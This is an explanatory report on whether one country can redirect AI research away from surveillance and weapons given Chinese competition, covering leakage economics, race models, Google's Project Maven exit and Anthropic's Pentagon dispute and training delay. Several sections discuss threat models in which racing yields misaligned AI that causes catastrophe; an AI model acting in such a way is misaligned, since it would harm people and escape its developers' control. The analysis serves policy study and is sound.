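# International coordination on AI development, and the obstacle of surveillance and military AI research in China and elsewhere

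## What does it mean to redirect AI research, and why might one country be unable to do it alone?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a general-purpose technology. The same methods can help a nurse interpret a patient's record or identify a face in a crowd. How much research goes into each use depends on who funds it, who buys the results, what the law permits and what researchers consider worthwhile. Redirecting AI research means changing those conditions, through public funding, regulation, government purchasing or professional norms, so that research continues but shifts from some applications to others. Proponents usually want less work on surveillance, weapons and replacing employees. The standard objection is that one country cannot do this alone, because China and other states will continue whatever research it gives up.

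### Acemoglu's argument that research leans the wrong way

The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has been making the economic case for redirecting AI research since at least 2021. In *The AI road not taken*, an excerpt from the 2021 Boston Review essay "Redesigning AI", he complains that most AI research on production aims at automation, and that much of the field still works on tools that governments and companies use to monitor and manipulate people. He argues that research could have gone elsewhere, for example into software that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil in real time, similar tools for nurses, and cryptographic methods that protect privacy. Academics have published a good deal on these cryptographic methods, but companies have built little with them.

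Markets can misdirect AI research partly because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a deal. A company that sells facial recognition to a repressive government collects the fee, but the people who lose their liberties are not part of the sale. *Harms of AI* (Acemoglu, 2023) adds that the market also steers researchers. Companies that profit from personal data will pay for better ways to exploit it, while consumers who want tools to protect themselves have far less to spend. Researchers follow the demand, so the harm attracts more research of the same kind. Acemoglu doubts that more competition would help, since two platforms can exploit the same weakness as easily as one. At a Brookings (2021) event, he estimated that perhaps 200 or 300 people, in a dozen American and Chinese companies, make these choices about research.

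In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Acemoglu (2023) proposed ordinary policy tools. He asked for federal money for technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, on the model of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency whose competitions helped advance self-driving cars. He also wanted Congress to even out the taxes on labour (25–30%) and on equipment and computers (about 5%), and suggested that the workplace-safety regulator limit how closely employers may monitor their staff.

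Acemoglu himself calls the arguments in *Harms of AI* theoretical, and says the evidence cannot yet show whether the mechanisms matter in practice. Regulators would also struggle to tell research that creates new tasks for people from research that replaces them, because AI policy has no measure comparable to carbon content in climate policy. Some of Acemoglu's forecasts now look wrong too. In 2021 he expected human-level AI after the year 2200, if then, and saw no hope in the current approach. By August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that only someone with their head in the sand could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", a machine that only strings together words it has seen. But his argument for redirecting research does not depend on AI being weak, and he was still making it that July in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026).

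### The international caveat

*Harms of AI* covers the international problem in a single paragraph, headed "The international dimension". Acemoglu writes that rules in the United States and Europe on the use of data or on excessive automation may not be enough while the same practices stay almost completely unregulated in China. He adds that new international organisations may have to coordinate and monitor AI regulation across the world (the printed text has "deregulation", evidently a slip). The United Nations and China have each launched an AI body since then. But Acemoglu does not explain in that paragraph how restraint in one country would fail, or what might bring China into an agreement.

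In *Will Democracies Stand Up to Big Brother?*, Johnson, Acemoglu and Barmack (2023) favour limiting patents on surveillance technology, because venture capitalists are reluctant to back companies without strong patents and would invest elsewhere. This works only where patents matter, chiefly in the United States and other rich countries. They expect China to refuse any limits, since it has built up surveillance at home to suppress dissent and sells the tools abroad. The world would then split into one camp with safeguards and one without, and the democracies would have to use trade, admitting only products that comply fully with their surveillance rules. Unlike a global organisation, this remedy assumes that China will refuse to cooperate and tries to limit the damage.

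Other scholars were unsure that even domestic efforts to redirect AI would work. In *Acemoglu on AI, Democracy & Liberty*, the political scientist Ben Ansell responded to the list of remedies with "Oh, just that?" and noted that governing AI needs international cooperation in a world of ambitious autocracies. The economist Daniel Susskind, replying to Acemoglu in Boston Review, asked what happens if the effort to redirect AI fails, and thought nobody was taking that possibility seriously enough.

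### What "China will do it anyway" can mean

The objection covers quite different technologies. Surveillance AI, such as facial recognition, identifies, tracks or profiles people. Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, from logistics to targeting, and includes the language models that the US company Palantir supplies to militaries. Autonomous weapons are a narrower category of weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. An old example is Israel's Harpy drone, which circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects. Much of this technology is dual use, meaning that it has civilian as well as military or police uses. *AI and the State in China*, a set of slides on Chinese AI firms, describes how a company can train facial recognition on video from government cameras and then develop a version for shops. A rule against the police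 version would also have to address the shop version.

The objection also combines claims that can be true or false separately. One is about leakage, which is the share of the work one country gives up that others take up in response. If an American company turns down a contract for police cameras and a Chinese company wins it, the work has leaked. But if the Chinese company was going to build the same cameras for its own police anyway, nothing has leaked, and the world has slightly less of this research than before. So the existence of Chinese surveillance research is not, by itself, evidence of leakage.

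Competitive cost is the income or power that a country loses by holding back. It can be large even without leakage, as when a country forgoes a weapon that a rival army was going to build anyway. It can also be close to zero. Acemoglu argues in his testimony that intensive monitoring of workers does little for productivity. If he is right, a country that restricts it gives up little income.

Diffusion is another obstacle, because a country that stops work on a tool may still find it on sale from abroad or free to download. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and adapt them. One such model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight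 models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January. The trade conditions that Johnson, Acemoglu and Barmack propose could keep out cameras but would do much less to keep out models that can be downloaded.

### How far apart the United States and China are

This argument is stronger if China can do the work that others drop, and it has the researchers to do so. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024, compared with 7.6% for the United States, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The United States leads in private investment, with $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times what China disclosed. According to the Index, this comparison probably understates Chinese spending because of state funding.

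Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Claude Fable 5.2 from the US company Anthropic in November 2026. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the US agency NIST put that Chinese model about eight months behind in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

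Yet the Stanford report says the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. That is hard to reconcile with Stanford's lower figure from March unless the two measure different things. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models had slipped to as much as nine months behind.

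Some of this difference comes from the units, since a 3% lead in score and a seven-month lag can describe the same two models. SPAR (2026), a research project, found that the measured gap varies almost fivefold depending on the metric. The gap also depends on the skill tested. Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard in July, but it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of writing software exploits, where the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the laggard's current level, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* How long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level is a forecast that depends on talent and compute, among other things.

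Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is one reason for the November pessimism. It comes mostly from specialised chips such as Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies had been renting these chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that the US government has tightened the rules on this. US companies have also made it harder to copy their models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Overall, a Chinese lag of four to nine months seems a fair estimate, with some chance that it widens.

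None of these numbers measures surveillance or weapons. Facial recognition does not need a frontier model, and *AI and the State in China* identified 7,837 facial recognition firms in China alone. An American lead of half a year in language models matters little for camera surveillance, but it matters more for the automated reading of messages.

### Whether the race is real or a lobbying line

American companies have emphasized competition with China, and critics accuse them of using it to fend off regulation. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects evidence for this charge. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to senators about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and told them that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm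 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

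That is good evidence of motive, but it does not make the claim false. Transformer makes a separate argument against the claim itself. Washington fears a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, and the article finds little sign that Beijing is pursuing it. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and the government has not moved to pool the country's compute, as a serious state programme would require. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, made a similar point to a US House committee in April 2026, saying that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and public services. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder has supported two of the think tanks whose influence on US chip controls it describes.

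People who think the rivalry is real can point to how well Chinese models perform. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July 2026. It had dropped to ninth by September, but the China scholar Samm Sacks called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). On September 8 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressive and malicious distillation of American models, a charge that several of the leading Chinese companies reject. Chinese officials are wary of American models too. That month their state security minister named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools that make it easier to find and "weaponise" security flaws, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). Sacks is also one of the critics in Transformer, where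 she asks whose agendas the rivalry serves. Her two positions are compatible, since companies can find it convenient to mention a rivalry that is real.

Whether China is racing for AGI is something of a side issue for redirection. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, so the worry about surveillance and weapons stands even if nobody in Beijing is pursuing AGI. But much of the urgency about a race comes from the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins lasting dominance, and better police cameras would not give a country that. An argument against slowing frontier models therefore does not carry over to a rule on facial recognition. Opposing such a rule requires separate evidence of leakage or cost, and Zuckerberg offered none in his warning.

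Describing AI development as a race may also help to make it one. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, in The Irish Times, reports that the historian Niall Ferguson sees one arms race among a few companies and another between the United States and China. He thinks Washington leaves the companies' race alone largely because of the race with China. Something similar can happen in China. Transformer reports that when the Trump administration published its Action Plan in 2025, with an opening line about a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

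## When does one country's change of direction fail, and when does it work?

How much a country achieves by giving up a line of research depends on its share of the world's work and on leakage, the proportion of the abandoned work that other countries replace. If a hypothetical country did 40% of the world's surveillance research and stopped, and other countries replaced 70% of that work, the world total would fall by 40% × (1 − 0.7) = 12%. If they replaced only 20%, the total would fall by 32%. If they replaced more than the country gave up, the total would rise.

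The 70% figure depends heavily on who the customers were. If A's companies sold cameras to foreign police forces, those forces can turn to another supplier, and leakage will be high. If the companies sold mainly to A's own police, and A stops buying as well as researching, most of the demand disappears. Leakage will also be higher if rivals abroad have idle engineers who can take up the work quickly than if they have to pull engineers off other projects. It also rises if A's researchers emigrate and continue their work elsewhere.

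Other countries also learn from A, so its withdrawal can slow them down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower in frontier AI that advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas. When the follower is six months behind, absorbed ideas supply 81% of its initial progress. It has fewer ideas left to absorb as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. Gan derives the 81% not from measurements but from a lead and a catch-up time that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed in a scenario. A simpler version of the calculation gives 58% for an eight-month lead and 94% for a four-month lead. The effect is probably smaller for facial recognition, since thousands of Chinese firms already know how to build it.

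Hemous (2013), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technical Change in a Global Economy*, cites estimates that carbon leakage would be 20% if the countries that the Kyoto Protocol required to reduce emissions did so, and that border taxes would halve it. But Hemous doubts such estimates because they leave out how research responds when production moves.

### Why researchers follow the market

Directed technical change, a branch of economics developed largely by Acemoglu, explains which technologies companies choose to improve. Companies hire scientists where an improvement will earn the most. A bigger market attracts research because the company can sell the improvement more widely. A higher price also attracts research, and this can favour a technology that lags behind, because its scarcity raises its price. Past knowledge matters too, because scientists build on earlier findings in their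 field.

When two technologies are close substitutes, the market effect outweighs the price effect, and research flows to whichever technology is already ahead. In Hemous's model, the ratio of their revenues equals the ratio of their productivities raised to the power ε − 1, where ε measures how easily buyers switch between them. With ε at 5, the value in the main simulations, a dirty technology twice as productive as the clean one earns 2⁴ = 16 times as much. Nearly all the scientists then work on the dirty one, and it gets further ahead.

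This self-reinforcement is called path dependence, and there is evidence for it outside the model. Hemous cites a study of the car industry in which higher fuel prices moved innovation from dirty to clean engines, and companies tended to keep innovating in the direction they had already taken. Something similar could happen in AI, where a company that has spent ten years on police contracts has the video, staff and customers for the next one. Path dependence also means a temporary policy can have a permanent effect, because once the alternative is ahead, companies improve it without further help.

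### Hémous's two countries

*The dynamic impact of unilateral environmental policies* (Hemous, 2016) examines whether one country can redirect research when another will not cooperate. In its model, the North is willing to act on the climate and the South does nothing. They trade a non-polluting good and a polluting one, which can be made with clean or dirty inputs. Carbon taxes in the North generally fail to make growth sustainable, and they increase innovation in the South's polluting sector. Subsidies for clean research combined with a tax on trade can make growth sustainable.

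The 2013 working paper describes the full mechanism. A Northern carbon tax raises the cost of making chemicals, cement and metals there, so production moves South. Research follows production, and Southern scientists mostly improve dirty technology because it is more advanced there. As industry leaves, the North's market for clean technology shrinks. The replacement rate in the leakage formula can then exceed 100%. Hemous proves that if the South starts with even a slight edge in the polluting sector, and its clean technology lags far enough behind, the North cannot avert disaster by taxing carbon and dirty research, however high it sets the two taxes. In the simulations, warming reaches a disastrous 6°C after 50 years if there is no policy, and under free trade the Northern taxes cannot delay it. If the two countries did not trade, the same taxes would delay it by 85 years.

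A subsidy for clean research works differently from a tax on dirty research because it brings scientists from other industries into the polluting ones. The tax drives many scientists out, into industries such as electronics or textiles, where they do nothing for clean steel. With the subsidy, the North gets better at making steel cleanly, and eventually makes it more cheaply than the South and exports it, while the South moves into other goods. A tariff keeps the Northern industry in business in the meantime, and the North can drop both the tariff and the subsidy once it is ahead.

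Subsidies alone can fail if the South has specialised so completely in the polluting good that all its scientists work on it. But in the simulations the North did almost as well without the trade tax. The losses were equivalent to giving up 24.75% of world consumption in every period, against 24.64% with the tax. When the two countries act together the loss is 6.36%, so in this version of the model acting alone is possible, but the loss is nearly four times as large.

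Most of that penalty disappears if ideas spread between countries. When Hemous lets the lagging country partly catch up with the leading one, the penalty for acting alone falls to between 6.6% and 6.9%. Clean technology developed in the North can then become good enough for Southern companies to adopt, and the South no longer has to give up the polluting industry. Carbon taxes on their own can still fail. *The Unilateral Implementation of a Sustainable Growth Path with Directed Technical Change*, a follow-up by van den Bijgaart, adds that if the countries outside the coalition do most of the world's innovation, as a large rival might, the coalition has to get clean production to move to them.

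These results are theoretical and only roughly calibrated, but Hemous cites one finding that fits them. Countries that committed to the Kyoto Protocol cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but the carbon in what they consumed did not change. For AI, simply banning surveillance research resembles the carbon tax, while publicly funding an alternative resembles the subsidy, and the funding has to produce something that foreign buyers would choose for themselves.

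### Where the comparison with carbon breaks down

The mechanism in Hemous's model might work for commercial uses of AI but hardly at all for political policing, because it depends on buyers accepting a substitute. A builder who buys steel does not care how the mill heated its furnace, and a shop that only wants to count its visitors could switch to software that protects their privacy. But a police force that wants to identify protesters needs software that can identify them, and no improvement in privacy technology will make it a substitute.

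The Southern country in the model can also stop making the polluting good because it can import the good instead, but few governments would stop making weapons and buy them from a rival.

States want military capability partly because others have it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula: a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its opponent's, where ψ measures the rivalry. If the opponent advances by two units while the country pauses, the country's security falls by 2ψ, although its own systems are no worse. But in this formula an extra unit of capability is worth the same to the opponent whatever the first country does. The opponent therefore has no reason to do more research when the first country stops, so leakage is zero and the whole loss comes from advances the opponent would have made anyway.

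Surveillance also differs from carbon emissions in a way that favours acting alone. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so a country gains little from a cut that others offset. Surveillance mainly harms the people under it, so a country that stops its own police from scanning faces protects its residents even if every engineer on the project moves abroad. The leakage formula doesn't properly measure that benefit because it uses the world total.

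### Racing when everyone shares the danger

The competitive disadvantage changes if the technology might also cause a disaster that harms the developer. Much later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

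In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth its safety level s times e. But with n similar teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the cut raises the risk of disaster in those wins by x. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

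Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. With μ at 2 and full enmity (e = 1), their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, though the effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. More knowledge increases the risk in this table because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving enmity reduces the risk with five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

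The paper's formulas can be applied to a team that drops out, although the paper does not discuss this case. If one of five uninformed teams leaves under full enmity, the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 50%, but the team that left gets nothing, since it values a rival's success no more than a disaster. If it had stayed, its expected payoff would have been 0.08 (a one-in-five chance of winning times a 40% chance that its AI works). At half the enmity, the four remaining teams take full precautions and the team that left gets 0.5, slightly more than the 0.48 it would get by staying. So a team can do better by leaving if it doesn't mind losing very much, which is true in some rivalries.

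Later models are closer to the situation of states. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. They also qualify the earlier result on information. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In this model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off from using the technology unless it catches up, which gives the leader some room to slow down.

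Gan tries to quantify that room for frontier AI. In the main simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and 27% if both pause for 12 months. Pausing alone gives nearly all the benefit of a joint pause, but only for those 12 months, after which the follower overtakes the leader. The result also rests on the generous assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by defending against the other's AI, and the starting risks come from a scenario. Gan also finds that some domestic rules that make the leader safer increase the danger for the world, because they slow the leader late in the race and let a less careful follower catch up.

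### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Much of the disagreement about unilateral restraint is about which of two simple games describes the race. In each cell of the two tables below, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

**Stag hunt**

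| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The games differ only in the payoff for racing against a country that holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 5, so A does better by racing whatever B does. Both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain the other will hold back has the most to gain by racing.

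The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, racing while B holds back gives A 3, less than the 4 from joint restraint. Each country does best by matching the other, so joint restraint and joint racing are both stable. If B holds back with probability p, restraint gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for A only if p is at least two-thirds.

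A country can lower the required probability by reducing how much it would lose if betrayed. If the payoff for holding back against a racing rival were 1 instead of 0, a probability of one-half would be enough. A leader that is a year ahead, like Gan's, is in roughly this position.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, because being the only one to race is not an advantage if racing could destroy the winner too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that the incentives favour cooperation once the leading countries understand the risks. That condition is hard to meet because the disagreement is largely about what the risks are.

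In two models from 2026, the answer depends on the size of the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. Its formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states when the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that the technology is possible. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, racing is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Greater doubt about the technology lowers the upper threshold to about 2.2, and a smaller advantage to the winner lowers both thresholds.

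A government that thinks AI could cause human extinction could easily meet the threshold of 8.9, but one that expects an expensive accident could not. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, but their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and summits, which don't show what a government would give up. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

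*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and suggests that the results may also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only possible outcome. When it is moderate, the companies can either race or keep pace with safety research, and when it is high, they cannot sustain an all-out race. Both outcomes are possible at moderate risk because a rival's progress cuts into a company's profits, so slowing down costs a company less if its rival slows down too. In one example of moderate risk, a leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start, a small loss but enough to deter it from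 slowing down alone.

Other recent work mostly confirms that the assumptions determine the result. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative shared risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of safety progress, but acknowledges that real races may also include companies and smaller states.

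Very little of this applies to surveillance. Police cameras do not threaten to destroy the government that installs them, so they lack the shared danger that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Even the prisoner's dilemma may not fit, because in it both sides prefer joint restraint to joint racing. A government that wants to watch its citizens may prefer joint racing, a situation that game theorists call deadlock, and promises from Washington will not change that preference. The stag hunt is more plausible for autonomous weapons, because an accidental war would hurt both sides, but those weapons are far less dangerous than the superintelligence in the models.

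### When acting alone works

A country can reduce the world total by itself if leakage is low. Leakage is most likely to be low when the country's own government was the main customer, or when foreign researchers depended on its ideas. It is least likely to be low for standard products that several countries already export. Even with low leakage, the country has to be able to withstand the competitive disadvantage.

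Where leakage is high, the country needs an alternative that others want. In Hemous's model this is clean technology good enough for the South to adopt without a treaty, and the equivalent in AI might be a fraud detector that works on encrypted data. The country can also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, because each side would lose by leaving it. When the rewards for being first are high, though, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too wide nor too narrow. With dual-use technology, the shared discoveries may also help the work that the laggard promised to avoid.

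A country that controls a scarce input can slow others as well as itself. The United States is trying to do this with export controls on advanced chips. In Gan's model, the follower takes longer to catch up if it does less research of its own or if fewer ideas reach it, which gives the leader more room to hold back. The input has to be hard to replace and the target has to need it, so control over the best chips slows work on frontier models more than work on facial recognition.

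Finally, a first move can work if others copy it. Suppose A in the stag hunt holds back first, B can see this, and A cannot quickly reverse it. B then gets 4 for holding back and 3 for racing, so it holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 4 for holding back and 5 for racing, so it races. Fudenberg and Koh describe a version of this in which the leader slows to the pace of safety research, the follower races until it draws level, and both then keep to the safe pace. The leader gives up its lead and must be able to see what the follower is building. The longer companies can hide their most advanced models before releasing them, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before anyone responds. In the moderate range of risk, a long enough delay makes joint restraint impossible.

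## What happened when a country or company held back or tried to hold others back?

### Google leaves Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the best-known test of whether military AI work moves elsewhere when one company gives it up. The Pentagon had started Maven a year earlier to identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage automatically, because its analysts could not keep up with the video. Google supplied software under a contract that its cloud chief valued at about $9 million. When employees found out, some 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

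Maven continued with other suppliers, and Palantir became the main one. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which by then combined satellite images, drone video and other data to help officers find targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. So other companies seem to have taken over nearly all the work that Google gave up, although it is hard to tell how much time the Pentagon lost in the handover.

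Much of the work was always likely to move to other companies, because the Pentagon still wanted the software and had several American companies to choose from. The case is good evidence that one company cannot stop a government programme, but almost no evidence about what China does when the US government stops one.

Google's restraint did not last either. In February 2025 the company removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two of its executives justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, which is the standard objection to holding back.

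### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's model Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the company did not object to military work as such. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It was worried about surveillance of Americans. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also argued that current models were too unreliable to select targets on their own. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use but would not let a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

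The talks broke down at the end of February 2026. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department shut out a supplier on national security grounds. He issued the formal determination on 3 March.

Rival laboratories were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's wording, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes" but said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance. The contract also barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit on weapons is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, because the Pentagon can change its own policy.

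Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2-1 that the Pentagon could apply that label under a separate legal power. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the department considered authorised by contract. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy it.

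In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse because it saw no legal question of wider importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

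As with Maven, the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers, though they may not be perfect substitutes. In a 20 October brief supporting Anthropic, seventeen former national security officials pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, according to MeriTalk. It is also unclear whether the two disputed uses have moved to other suppliers, because OpenAI and xAI could take over the Pentagon as a customer without building a mass surveillance system.

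The competitive disadvantage was unusual because the company's own government imposed it. In the models of races, a team that slows down risks losing to a rival, but nobody punishes it for slowing down. The former officials warned that other developers would now hesitate to build in safeguards that the Pentagon dislikes. They were arguing for one side, but the court's reasoning seems to apply to any company that writes limits into its model. Still, the penalty did not cripple Anthropic, which went public in November in a record-breaking stock market debut.

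### Anthropic delays a training run

Later that month Anthropic slowed its own research. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

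The delay will probably make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is mainly because research continues, so the company can start its pretraining run in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

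The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the research itself. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI speeds up AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one held back. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not confirm each other.

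Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. The shares rose on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors weren't worried, because an index provider was adding the stock that day and some funds had to buy it. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos from February to June may be a better guide to the effect of a delay. Amodei wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk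 of a several-month model lead."

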